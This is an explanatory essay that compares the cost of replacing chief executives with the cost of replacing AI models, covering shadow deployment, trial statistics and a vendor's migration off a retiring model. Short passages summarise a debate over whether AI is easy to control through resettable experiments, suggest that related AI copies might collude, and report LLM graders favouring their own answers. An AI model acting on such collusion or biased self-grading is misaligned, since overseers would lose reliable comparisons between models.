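# Are AI models easier to replace than chief executives? Parallel trials, shadow deployment and lock-in

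## What replacing a chief executive costs, and what replacing an AI model means

An organisation that relies on an AI model must sometimes decide whether to replace it. Boards of directors, which hire and dismiss chief executives on behalf of shareholders, face a similar decision, and economists have spent decades asking why they dismiss so few. Part of the answer is that a company has one chief executive at a time, so its board cannot compare two of them running the company over the same year. An AI model is a file that can run in many copies at once, so an organisation can test a possible successor on the same tasks before switching.

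That difference is the basis for the argument that AI models are cheap to replace and will stay so. The argument depends on how well anyone can tell whether a successor is better and on how much switching costs. Research on chief executives has produced estimates of both. Here, "incumbent" means the executive or model now doing the job, and "candidate" means the one that might take over.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

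Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated that about 2% of chief executives at large American companies were dismissed each year. Companies tend to be vague about why a chief has left, so Taylor went through Wall Street Journal stories on departures between 1970 and 2006, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Taylor's business school. Taylor counted a departure as a dismissal if the company or the newspaper described it as one, or if no death, illness or new job explained it. Hamilton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Family CEOs, Turnover, and Firm Performance*, applied similar rules to a later sample and classed 601 of 2,406 departures (25%) as forced.

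*Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) uses a sample from 1998 to 2018 in which about 12% of firms changed their chief executive in a given year, including 3% that forced the chief out. A quarter of departures were therefore dismissals, which news reports tend to confuse with a quarter of chief executives being dismissed.

Recent headline figures need the same care because they are percentages of departures rather than of all companies. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), 39.8% of the chief executives who left companies in the Russell 3000 share index in 2025 were forced out, after a record 41.6% in 2024 and a low of 18.7% in 2017. The 2024 figure corresponds to 134 people across roughly 3,000 companies, or about 4.5% of firms, compared with 48 people and 1.6% in 2017. Dismissal does seem to have become more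 common, although exechange uses its own scoring system and its counts do not match Taylor's exactly.

Researchers also disagree about which departures to count as dismissals. Jenter and Lewellen (2020) note that earlier studies found the yearly chance of a forced exit only 2 to 6 percentage points higher for the worst tenth of performers than for the best tenth, which seems a surprisingly small gap. But many recorded retirements may be dismissals. In earlier work, the same two economists used the departure rate of the very best performers to estimate how many chiefs leave willingly, and concluded that up to half of all replacements were related to past performance. Half of a 12% turnover rate would be 6% a year, three times Taylor's figure. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) also classified departures without relying on news reports, using a statistical model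 instead, and estimated a rate of 1.2%. The disagreement matters because the best-known estimates of what a dismissal costs start from how rare dismissals are.

### What a dismissal costs

In Taylor's account, a board cannot observe a chief executive's ability directly. It estimates ability from profits, which also reflect luck, and from other signs, such as changes in market share or how the chief spends the working day. The board revises its estimate each year and dismisses the chief once the estimate falls far enough below what an unknown replacement would probably deliver. The more a dismissal costs, the larger that gap must be before the board acts.

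Taylor then estimated how much replacement would have to cost for boards in the model to dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards do. The average board behaved as if replacing its chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of that to entrenchment, meaning protection from replacement that serves the incumbent or the directors rather than the shareholders. A dismissal takes up directors' time, causes them stress and sometimes ends a friendship. In the model, boards without entrenchment would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year, and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

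Celentano and Mello extend this kind of model and try to separate entrenchment from a real loss. They infer the real cost mainly from how poor profits are in the year of a dismissal, and the directors' personal cost mainly from how rare dismissals are. Entrenchment, as they measure it, therefore includes anything that makes boards hesitate without showing up in profits, even sensible caution that the model leaves out.

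Sources give different dollar figures for Taylor's result. The paper's abstract puts the cost at $200 million, while Knowledge at Wharton reports a perceived cost of $1.3 billion, of which $300 million is real and $1 billion is entrenchment. The two accounts probably describe the same split applied to firms of different sizes. Remesal gives Taylor's total as 6% of a firm's assets, which is $200 million for a company with $3.3 billion of assets and $1.3 billion for one with about $22 billion. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026) cites real costs of 1.33% to 2.18% of assets from Taylor and one other study. That is 22% to 36% of the 6% total, and the real share in Wharton's figures, 23%, falls within that range. The $1.3 billion figure still deserves extra suspicion, because Taylor found entrenchment close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500.

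The other study, Nickerson's *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (2013), estimates the cost of switching chief executives at 20% of the median firm's annual earnings. Later estimates differ in the total, but much less in how it breaks down. The most recent, Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (2025), covers North American public companies up to 2019.

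| Estimate | Dismissals per year | Real cost, share of assets | Cost boards act on, share of assets | Cost boards act on, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 2% | 1.3–2.2% | about 6% | at least $200 million |
| Remesal | 1.2% | no split | 3.4% | $64 million |
| Celentano and Mello | 3% | 2.6% | 8.7% | $187 million |
| Lyman | 3% | 0.7% | 4.4% | about $98 million |

Remesal's total is roughly half of Taylor's. He attributes the gap to different data and a different model, and suspects that the news-based method misclassifies some departures. Researchers who split the total put the real cost at between a sixth and about a third of it, and attribute the rest to reluctance.

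It is less clear why boards are reluctant. Friendship between directors and the chief executive does not seem to be the main reason, since boards with many independent directors are not much less reluctant. Lyman finds the effective cost only about 15% higher on boards with few independent directors. Remesal finds a 4% difference in the same direction at big firms and the opposite pattern at small ones, where he suspects the real obstacle is a shortage of suitable replacements. Taylor, in a summary of the 2010 paper, adds that shareholders might knowingly accept some entrenchment to attract a talented executive.

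### What a board can find out before it switches

Lyman's estimates also show how little boards know. Chief executives differ in ability by a standard deviation of 2.1% of assets in yearly profit, while luck moves a single year's profit by 6.7%. With numbers like these, the share of the board's original uncertainty about its chief that remains after *t* years is

1 / (1 + *t* × (2.1 / 6.7)²)

About two-thirds of the uncertainty remains after five years, and about 40% after fifteen. The average chief executive in Lyman's sample serves a little over eight years, so a typical board parts with its chief executive before resolving half of its initial uncertainty. It knows less about an outsider, whom it has not been watching.

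For the median firm, Lyman puts the gap between a very good chief (95th percentile) and a very poor one (5th percentile) at $155 million a year, and the real cost of a change at $15 million. If a board knew it had a very poor chief and replaced that person with an average one, the firm would recover the real cost in under three months. On these figures, much of the damage comes from boards not knowing how good their chief is, and the cost of the switch itself is modest.

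Celentano and Mello reach a similar conclusion by studying succession plans, in which a board identifies, trains and interviews possible successors ahead of time. Their model implies that a plan makes the board's assessment of an internal candidate 25% more accurate and cuts the real cost of changing chief executives by up to a third. It also implies that shareholders gain more from the better information than from the savings. Yet boards behave as if adopting a plan cost 4% of the firm's assets, and only about a third of the firm-years in the sample had one. In a survey that Geelen and Hajda cite, 49% of boards could not have named a permanent successor if they had needed one.

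An open contest between internal candidates is the closest a company comes to a parallel trial. Eric Chan, an accounting researcher at the University of Texas, and two colleagues examined 1,575 of these contests at S&P 1500 companies between 2002 and 2016. According to Texas McCombs' *Execs Passed Over for CEO Find Better Jobs*, 34% of the losing contenders left within a year, taking their knowledge and contacts with them. Some would have left anyway, but those who went were often valuable executives. 46% of them joined bigger companies, and their pay rose by a third on average. When the board had already named an heir, the most able of the passed-over executives were 30% less likely to leave. A company can therefore avoid much of the loss by not holding a contest, but then it can't compare the candidates in this way.

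Disney lost a senior executive this way in 2020. It chose Bob Chapek, who ran the theme parks, over Kevin Mayer, who ran streaming, to succeed Bob Iger as chief executive, and Mayer left for TikTok within three months. Iger replaced Chapek in 2022. A contest of this kind shows how well each contender runs a division while somebody else runs the company, which is only limited evidence of how they would do in the top job.

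A board can try someone in the top job by appointing an interim chief executive, but only after the incumbent has left, so it has no one doing the job at the same time for comparison. In their model of how boards learn about successors, Geelen and Hajda treat an interim chief as costing nothing and adding nothing.

### What it means to replace an AI model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set by training on data. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Most organisations never hold the weights. Instead, they pay by use to send requests over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model on its own computers. Providers also retire old models. Requests to a retired model fail, so its users have to move to another. For them, this is closer to a chief executive's sudden resignation than to a dismissal, because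 they did not choose the change.

In the simplest case, replacing a model means changing one name in a settings file. Real applications usually also have a prompt, which is the written instructions and material that the model receives with each request, and a harness, which is the software that supplies the model with instructions, context and tools such as a search engine or a company database. The model may also have been fine-tuned, or trained further on the user's own examples. Fine-tuning changes only that model's weights, so the work does not carry over to a successor. Engineers call moving a working application from one model to another a migration.

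Most models do a much narrower job than a chief executive, such as answering customers or drafting code, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to them. Replacing either involves the same kinds of cost, however. Replacement cost is everything an organisation loses or spends in switching from the incumbent to a candidate, and it has five parts: search, evaluation, rebuilding, disruption and internal resistance.

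The search for candidates is the most visible expense of replacing a chief executive and one of the smallest. Recruitment firms charge about a third of the new chief's first-year pay, according to Chief Executive's *The Real Cost of Firing a CEO*. At the median pay in Lyman's sample, $3.7 million, the fee is about $1.2 million, less than a tenth of the real cost Lyman estimates. Someone looking for a new AI model can start with providers' price lists and published test results.

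Evaluation means working out whether a candidate would do this particular job better. Boards take years to do this, and their evaluation mostly stays unfinished. Evaluating a candidate model means giving it real or realistic work and having a person or another program judge its answers.

Rebuilding means redoing whatever the organisation had fitted to the incumbent. A new chief executive often replaces much of the senior team, and the new team needs time to form relationships and set a strategy. When an organisation replaces a model, engineers rewrite prompts, repeat the fine-tuning and adjust the harness.

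Disruption is the work that goes wrong or doesn't get done during the replacement. In Celentano and Mello's data, firms without a succession plan became less profitable relative to their industry, with a drop of 2.6 percentage points between the year before a dismissal and the year of it. The drop for firms with a plan was 1.7 points. A new model can disrupt work by failing at tasks its predecessor handled, even if it is better on average.

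Internal resistance to replacing a chief executive can come from directors who dread the conversation and from the incumbent. In *Succession*, an earlier version of their paper, Geelen and Hajda (2024) use a model to show that a chief executive who can sabotage the successor may become harder to remove, though sabotage can also get the chief executive fired. An AI model's users and the staff who work with it can also resist its replacement.

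A company is locked in to its chief executive when everyone knows of a better candidate but switching would lose money. Suppose the better candidate would bring in an extra $40 million and the change would cost $55 million. The board then serves its shareholders by keeping the incumbent. If the change would cost only $15 million and the board keeps the incumbent because the directors are friends with them, the incumbent is entrenched.

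## The argument that AI models are easier to replace

The case for expecting AI models to stay cheap to replace rests on how easily people can copy and test them. It runs as follows:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can make identical copies of the model.
2. A tester can return a copy to the same starting state and repeat a test as often as needed.
3. A candidate can work on the incumbent's tasks while the incumbent is still doing them.
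4. An organisation can give the candidate part of the work and take it back if the results are poor.
5. So replacing a model is cheap, and will remain cheap.

Points 1 to 4 describe today's models fairly well, but the conclusion goes further than they justify. Of the five parts of replacement cost, copying and testing mainly reduce search and evaluation, and a gradual switch reduces disruption. None of the points makes it easier to rebuild the prompts, software and fine-tuning that an organisation has fitted to the old model, or to win over staff who prefer it.

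### Where the premises come from

Most of the people who supplied these premises were writing about other subjects. Shulman (2010) pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job would be cheap to copy, but the paper is about how related copies would treat one another.

The point about repeatable tests comes from Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. *AI is easy to control* argues that AI will be easier for people to control than other people are. They write that researchers can run many experiments on an AI and reset its "memories" each time, so that it cannot adapt to the experimenters. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the passage and disputes it. Pope has also argued that restoring an AI's exact original state keeps one experiment from interfering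 with the next. Belrose thinks that even someone who could only change an AI's instructions would be better placed than someone managing a person, because they could run many controlled experiments on the AI.

Pope and Belrose examine how to make an AI behave as its developers intend, and they don't discuss replacing one. But the same procedure also helps someone choose between two models. A tester can give both the same hundred tasks from a clean start, then repeat the tasks with different instructions. Repeated interviews with an executive can't each start clean, because the executive remembers the earlier ones.

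An organisation that does not hold a model's weights can repeat a test only while the provider keeps the model available and unchanged. A model may also give different answers to the same question, because most applications have it choose its words partly at random. Testers therefore run each task several times and look at how much the results vary.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked what the economics of delegation implies for AI risk, and in particular how large "agency rents" might be. An agency rent is what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to have the job done, because the person who delegated the work cannot watch closely or has few alternatives. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition could hold these rents down, since copying an AI is easier and faster than training another skilled person. An employer who could auction a job among otherwise identical agents would choose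 the one with the smallest incentive problem. But they add that rents tend to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor.

Economists have since begun to model AI services as contracts. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, lists several of these models, including one by Velasevic and colleagues in which users can end a service at any time based on its performance. The prospect of dismissal gives a chief executive a reason to work harder. Su tested whether incentives affect AI models by giving two of them 60 tasks with checkable results, in 240 runs altogether. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, though a sample of that size could miss a small one. The result suggests that the benefit of easy replacement is being able to choose a better model, and that threatening to replace the current model will not improve it.

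### How copying can protect an incumbent

A second copy of the incumbent model does the job no better than the first, so competition has to come from a different model. But copying increases the supply of candidates, because thousands of organisations can use the same model at once, whereas a company that wants another company's chief executive has to lure that person away. Executives who lose a contest for the job may also resign and join a competitor, a risk that companies don't face when they choose between models.

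This abundance could eventually leave buyers with less choice. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) compares AI agents with software companies, which can copy a product at little cost, and a few companies now dominate many types of software as a result. A popular agent doesn't run out of hours as a human consultant does, so it need not turn clients away, and one with a very large lead in reputation might take most of the market. Its rivals would then have little real work with which to show that they had improved. This forecast rests on an analogy rather than measurements, but it shows that easy copying can help an incumbent as well as a challenger.

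Carlier and Davidson's auction also needs bidders who compete, and closely related models might not. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. His paper is about emulated brains, so it is weak evidence about present-day language models, but it gives a reason to prefer candidates that are not close relatives of the incumbent.

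Someone also has to judge the bids. Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. An owner who can't tell good work from bad can't choose between two agents by running them side by side.

### Whether the model in use is still the model that passed the test

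Byrnes's objection to Pope and Belrose concerns AI that keeps learning while in use. Solving a hard problem slightly changes a person's brain, and Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to change its own weights in a similar way as it works. A tester could still reset a copy in the laboratory. But once the AI in use has done anything, even read the morning newspaper, it differs from the version that passed the tests, and the test results become "open to question". Byrnes accepts that the language models of 2023 did not change their weights as they worked.

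Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that testers can include learning in the experiment by letting an AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. That seems a good answer for changes that take hours or days, but it is less convincing for the changes that worry Byrnes, which take years. In the same discussion, Byrnes imagines that employers could instantly clone an adult worker. He thinks they would mostly clone capable generalists and let them learn each job, because no catalogue could cover every combination of specialities that employers need. As the clones learned, each would gradually become a worker whom nobody had tested.

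Replacing an AI model becomes harder after the first year or so. The initial choice between two new models is sound because each is still close to the version that the testers saw. Later, the incumbent has a year of experience that no new candidate has. Comparing them then measures that experience along with the model, so an owner may keep an inferior model because of its experience in the job.

A milder version of this problem already exists. Su describes personal agents that hold an account, a mailbox, long-term memory and a record of past work, and writes that "replacement destroys continuity". The owner can copy the stored memory to the candidate, but the candidate may not make good use of notes that another model wrote, and the owner cannot recall emails that the incumbent has already sent. In Su's mathematical model, replacement also reduces the weight that the agent gives to future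 rewards to zero, so the agent has no reason to work harder now for rewards later.

Byrnes also argues that people may not use an easy technical solution even when one exists, a point that applies to more ordinary software. Boards have always been able to study possible successors more closely than they do.

### How a board learns about a successor

Geelen and Hajda offer an explanation in their 2026 model of succession. A chief executive's ability is either high, which adds one unit of profit a year, or low, which adds nothing. The same goes for a designated successor, who works in a more junior post. As in Taylor's account, the board has to infer ability from noisy signals, which are profits for the chief and news of their work for the successor.

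Let S be the probability, in the board's view, that the successor has high ability. The board updates it like this:

change in S = φ² × S(1 − S) × (news − expected news)

The speed of learning, φ, is higher when the signal is less noisy. S(1 − S) measures how unsure the board is. It equals 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when the board is 90% sure, so the same surprise shifts an undecided board's belief almost three times as far. News that matches expectations doesn't change the board's belief. The board revises its view of the chief executive by the same rule, using profits as the signal.

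The paper's baseline value of φ is 0.5, which makes for slow learning. A board that starts at even odds and watches one successor for *t* years will judge that person's ability correctly with probability

N(φ√*t* / 2)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 60% after one year and 69% after four. If the board could watch a hundred independent copies of the successor, it would collect a hundred years of observation in one year and be right about 99% of the time.

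Copies of an AI model come close to this, but averaging over many copies removes only random noise and leaves any error they all share. For example, if the test tasks are easier than the real job, a thousand copies will all look better at the job than they are.

Appointing a new chief costs a fixed amount, K, and each search for an outside candidate costs extra. The baseline K is 0.4, or about five months of the difference between a good chief and a poor one. Because these costs are hard to recover, the board benefits from watching a successor before it commits. It can promote that person if the news is good, or look for another successor if the news is bad and lose only the cost of the search. Economists call this benefit an option value, and it makes the chance to observe worth paying for even if the successor looks no better than an outsider at the start.

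This result depends on the board being able to learn about a successor. In the model, boards that can't do this don't keep a successor and instead hire from outside when they need a chief, because a successor they know nothing about is no better than a stranger and costs money sooner. If the model is right, some of the hesitation that Taylor attributed to entrenchment could be sensible waiting.

Geelen and Hajda also find that faster learning about successors lengthens the average chief executive's tenure, because better-tested successors perform better and need replacing less often. An organisation that runs excellent trials might likewise replace its AI models less often than one that runs poor trials, so a low replacement rate would not by itself show lock-in.

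The fixed cost matters more when the new appointee will not stay long. Geelen and Hajda prove that a board will leave the post empty for the time being if K exceeds

expected yearly benefit / (interest rate + yearly chance of an outside departure)

An outside departure is one that the board did not choose, such as a death. With the paper's values, an appointee with even odds of being good brings an expected benefit of 0.5 a year, the interest rate is 4% and the chance of an outside departure is 10%, so the limit is about 3.6. If the appointee is an AI model and providers retire such models after one year on average, the limit falls to about 0.5. A model has much less time than a chief executive to earn back the cost of installing it, so switching has to be much cheaper to be worthwhile.

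### Why boards stop looking when the chief does well

So far the speed of learning has been fixed. Geelen and Hajda then let the board decide how closely to study the successor, at a cost of L × φ⁴. The best speed is

φ\* = S(1 − S) × √V″ / (2√L)

V″ is the curvature of the firm's value as the successor's prospects change. It is large when good news about the successor would add much more value than equally bad news would remove. If the chief looks excellent, the board will probably not promote the successor soon, whatever it learns. V″ is then small, so the board puts little effort into learning about the successor, and it knows little about them if the chief leaves unexpectedly.

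The evidence for this warning is mostly company histories. Roberto Goizueta ran Coca-Cola for sixteen years until his death in 1997, and the board forced out his successor, Doug Ivester, after 25 months. Ford replaced Mark Fields three years after he took over from Alan Mulally, who had rescued the company. These cases fit the model only loosely, because both boards had plenty of time to observe the successor. Goizueta had mentored Ivester for a decade, and Fields had helped to design Mulally's strategy. Successors to outstanding chiefs also tend to look worse by comparison, however carefully the board chose them.

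Long-serving chiefs are less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Geelen and Hajda suggest a sharper test of the model, which predicts that this protection grows faster at firms with less structured ways of evaluating successors. That prediction has not yet been tested.

The formula suggests that cheap trials only partly solve the problem for AI. If L falls to a quarter of its old value and V″ stays the same, the best speed of learning doubles for every owner, so those with a good incumbent still learn more slowly than those with a bad one, by the same proportion. An owner who would gain nothing from the answer has no reason to run a trial at any price. For other owners, total spending on learning quadruples because they buy so much more of it. This result depends on the cost function that Geelen and Hajda chose, but organisations with cheap trials will plausibly run a great many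 of them.

L also stays above zero because trials take staff time. Suppose a company sends 1,000 past requests to a candidate, and the candidate's answers differ from the incumbent's in 200 cases that matter. If an employee needs three minutes to judge each case, judging them takes ten hours. Somebody also has to choose the requests and decide what counts as a good answer. Running more copies of the candidate doesn't shorten any of this work, and a team that has had no complaints about its incumbent can easily postpone it.

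Unlike boards in the model, AI users have a reason to keep looking for a replacement even when they are satisfied. The model allows only two levels of ability, so once a board is certain its chief executive is good, no replacement can be better. New AI models often outperform the best earlier ones, so a satisfied user may still gain a lot by testing them. This reason disappears for a user whose incumbent already does a simple job almost perfectly. That user might not test a candidate for years, and would be badly prepared when the provider retired the incumbent.

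### What a trial is worth

Suppose that over the next year a candidate would be worth either 10 more or 10 less than the incumbent, with equal odds. Without a trial, the expected gain from switching is zero. Switching costs something, so nobody switches. A free trial that always gives the right answer lets the organisation switch only if the candidate is better, and is therefore worth

0.5 × max(0, 10 − K)

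where K is the cost of switching. Real trials make mistakes. If a trial is right 80% of the time, a favourable result means an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and 6 takes the place of 10 in the formula.

| Cost of switching (K) | Value of a free, perfect trial | Value of a free trial that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

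At K = 5, a trial must be right more than 75% of the time to have any value. At exactly 75%, the expected gain from switching after a favourable result is 5, which only covers the cost of the switch. An organisation with high switching costs therefore needs more accurate trials as well as better candidates. The table also shows the most an organisation should spend on a trial. With K = 5, even a perfect trial is not worth running if the staff time costs more than 2.5.

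The value of a trial also depends on when the organisation pays K. The formula assumes that it pays only after a favourable result. A board can't do that with a chief executive, because it has to appoint the person before it can watch them do the job. If it pays 5 at the start and can then drop a bad appointee immediately at no further cost, its expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. AI users usually pay part of K before the trial and the rest after a favourable result, since engineers may have to rewrite prompts before a candidate model can do the work. If they pay 3 of the 5 before the trial and 2 after it, the trial is worth 0.5 × (10 − 2) − 3 = 1.

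At K = 12, the organisation would lose 2 by switching even if it knew for certain that the candidate was better. A trial removes the uncertainty but does not lower K, so the organisation is locked in unless K falls or the gain grows. If the candidate stayed in use for two years and kept its advantage, the gain would be 20, which is more than K.

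## How shadow deployment compares a candidate with the model in use

In shadow deployment, an organisation sends real requests to both the candidate and the incumbent but uses only the incumbent's answers, so users never see the candidate's mistakes. This lets the organisation learn about the candidate before spending most of the money and effort that switching requires.

### From copied request to decision

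When a customer asks a bank's AI assistant why a payment failed, a shadow trial handles the question like this:

1. Software copies the request, along with everything else the incumbent receives, such as the customer's earlier messages.
2. The incumbent answers, and the customer sees that answer.
3. The candidate answers the copy, usually a moment later so that the customer doesn't have to wait for it.
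4. A log stores the request with both answers, and records how long each took and what it cost.
5. People or automated graders score the pairs. An automated grader is a model or metric that scores other models' answers in place of a person.
6. The organisation compares the scores with a standard it set beforehand. It then drops the candidate, adjusts the prompt and tries again, or moves on to a trial with real users.

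Copying requests to a shadow model is routine engineering. *Testing models with shadow variants*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, for example, shows customers how to set up a production model and a shadow model together.

Scoring is harder, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends using the cheapest checks on every pair and the most expensive on very few. It suggests having software check the format of every answer and measure the similarity of the answers in 10% to 20% of pairs, having a model grade 2% to 5% of pairs, and having people read fewer than 1%. The post gives no evidence for these percentages. Similarity is also a weak test, since two answers can be almost identical and still name different account numbers. If people read only the pairs that software has flagged,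 they won't find what it misses, so some of the pairs they read should be chosen at random.

If the two models are priced the same, copying every request to the candidate roughly doubles the computing bill, and grading the responses costs extra. Copying a random 5% of requests adds about 5% to the bill, or $1,000 a month for an application that spends $20,000.

The log can't show whether customers would have misunderstood the candidate's answers, asked again or given up. Only a trial with real users can measure those reactions, and it usually needs a larger sample.

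### Counting what the candidate fixes and breaks

A shadow trial gives both models the same requests, which makes small differences easier to detect. In this example, graders have marked both models' answers to 2,000 requests:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,540 | 60 |
| Incumbent wrong | 90 | 310 |

The incumbent is right 80% of the time and the candidate 81.5%. The 1,850 requests on which both were right or both were wrong do not help to separate them. In the other 150, the candidate fixed 90 of the incumbent's failures and broke 60 of its successes. If the models were equally good, each of those 150 cases would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

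(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, so the candidate is probably better on average.

If each model had instead answered a separate sample of 2,000 requests and got the same scores, a gap of at least 1.5 points would occur by chance about 23% of the time, partly because one model may get more of the easy requests. To match the precision of the paired trial, each model would need about four times as many requests.

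Even with pairing, a trial can be too small to be useful. With differences like these, 100 requests would favour the better model only about 70% of the time, but in the earlier example with a switching cost of 5, a trial had to be right more than 75% of the time to have any value.

The candidate also got 60 requests wrong that the incumbent had got right, which is 3% of the total. Engineers call these item-level regressions, and an average score doesn't show them. They matter most when they are concentrated in one type of request. If most of the 60 came from customers disputing a charge, the bank might reject the candidate or keep the incumbent for disputes.

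Some regressions result from random variation in a model's answers. Running the incumbent twice on the same requests shows how many to expect by chance. If the incumbent fails 40 requests on the second run that it handled correctly on the first, many of the candidate's 60 regressions may also be due to chance.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, replaced the model in one of its systems. The system answers questions from a set of documents, mostly for call-centre staff who are talking to customers, and handles 5.3 million interactions a month across six regions. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. Verint has to make this kind of replacement about once a year for every product built on a retiring model.

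The team tested the incumbent and the candidates on the same fixed questions instead of using live shadowing. It took 200 questions from each of two public collections, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and 51 from an internal set that resembled customer-service work. It later dropped SQuAD because the models made too few mistakes on it to show whether the automated graders could catch them.

Eleven models had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing, cost and regional availability. The team then eliminated candidates in stages:

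| Check | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Did not reliably produce the format that the product needs |
| Correctness | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B | No clear improvement on the incumbent |
| Speed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Typically 1.7 to 1.9 seconds per answer, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the incumbent |
| Style | Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on | Style faults in 7.5% of answers to internal questions, against 2.1% with the mode off |

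Five candidates remained. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best correctness scores, an estimated 12.8 points above the model in use on the internal questions. But it was in the highest price tier and available in only one of the four regions Verint listed outside the United States. Verint chose Qwen3-32B with reasoning off as its main model because it was in the lowest price tier and available in all four. It chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for file-processing work.

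Verint's rule was to remove a model if it was measurably less correct than the incumbent, but the team applied a stricter test. It removed Nova Lite and Gemma, which scored slightly above the incumbent on both test sets, because it could not be confident that they were better. With only 51 internal questions, a candidate that is just as good as the incumbent will often fail such a test. This standard favours the incumbent, which is an odd choice because the incumbent was about to become unavailable.

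Rewriting the prompt helped little. The team tried five new versions on Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some by software, and none was clearly better on both test sets. One raised correctness on the internal questions by about 8 points, but the model also answered "I don't know" more often (7.5% of the time, up from 2.1%) and did no better on HotpotQA. Prompts do not always transfer easily to a new model, but Casey and colleagues conclude that the old one "generalizes surprisingly well across models". Qwen3-32B did first need some examples of correct formatting.

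Live shadowing would have given Verint a far larger and more realistic sample than 51 questions, and would have shown which kinds of customer question got worse answers. At 5.3 million interactions a month, the 3% regression rate from the example above would mean about 159,000 worse answers.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Verint's best automated grader was another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted to check each answer against the source documents. To test it, three people marked a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. On the internal questions, they judged 40 answers right and 14 wrong. The grader passed 37 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones.

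After an adjustment for the small sample, that gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.905, the share of right answers that the grader passes. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it passes, is 0.375. A model's graded score mixes the two:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With Verint's rates, an observed score of 80% implies a true rate of about 80%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. An observed score of 85% implies about 90%, so the grader has shrunk a gap of more than 9 points to 5. A grader that often passes wrong answers makes models look more alike than they are, so an organisation that doesn't correct its scores may miss a candidate worth switching to.

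The corrected figures are still rough, because the false positive rate was estimated from only 14 wrong answers. Casey and colleagues put it between 0.19 and 0.58, with 90% confidence. Over that range, the same 5-point gap in observed scores could reflect a true gap of 7 to 15 points.

Verint instead ran a Bayesian analysis, which has an advantage over the simple formula because it combines uncertainty about the grader with uncertainty from the small test sets. But the analysis assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the grader sees it, whereas human markers had found 74% of the sample right. As a result, it turns Qwen3-32B's observed 81.9% on the internal questions into 60.8%, while the formula gives about 84%. It also shrinks differences between models when it should enlarge them. At the average error rates, a one-point difference in graded scores becomes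 about 0.6 points in Verint's method and 1.9 in the formula. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so Verint's choice of model probably stands, but the improvements it reported are likely to be too small.

### Graders that favour related models

Either correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. If two models are both right 80% of the time, but the grader passes 37.5% of the candidate's wrong answers and 47.5% of the incumbent's, the incumbent scores 2 points higher. The formula then enlarges this false gap to nearly 4 points.

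Such favouritism is common when models grade their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and answer quality did not explain the difference.

Models may favour their own answers when grading because they prefer text that is predictable to them, as their own text tends to be. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that were equally predictable to the grader. Among the most predictable answers, graders still favoured their own on coding tasks, and very slightly on health questions, so predictability does not fully explain the preference.

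A company choosing a new model is more likely to use a grader related to one of the contenders than to use a contender itself. The evidence of bias toward related models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found a preference in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models grade smaller relatives. Gemma and Llama gave their relatives win rates 3.8% and 2.6% higher than the other graders did, but Qwen gave its relative a win rate 2.8% lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong evidence that leading models graded their own families more leniently.

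Some of the older evidence also overstates models' bias toward their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Early studies did not separate such correct preferences from bias.

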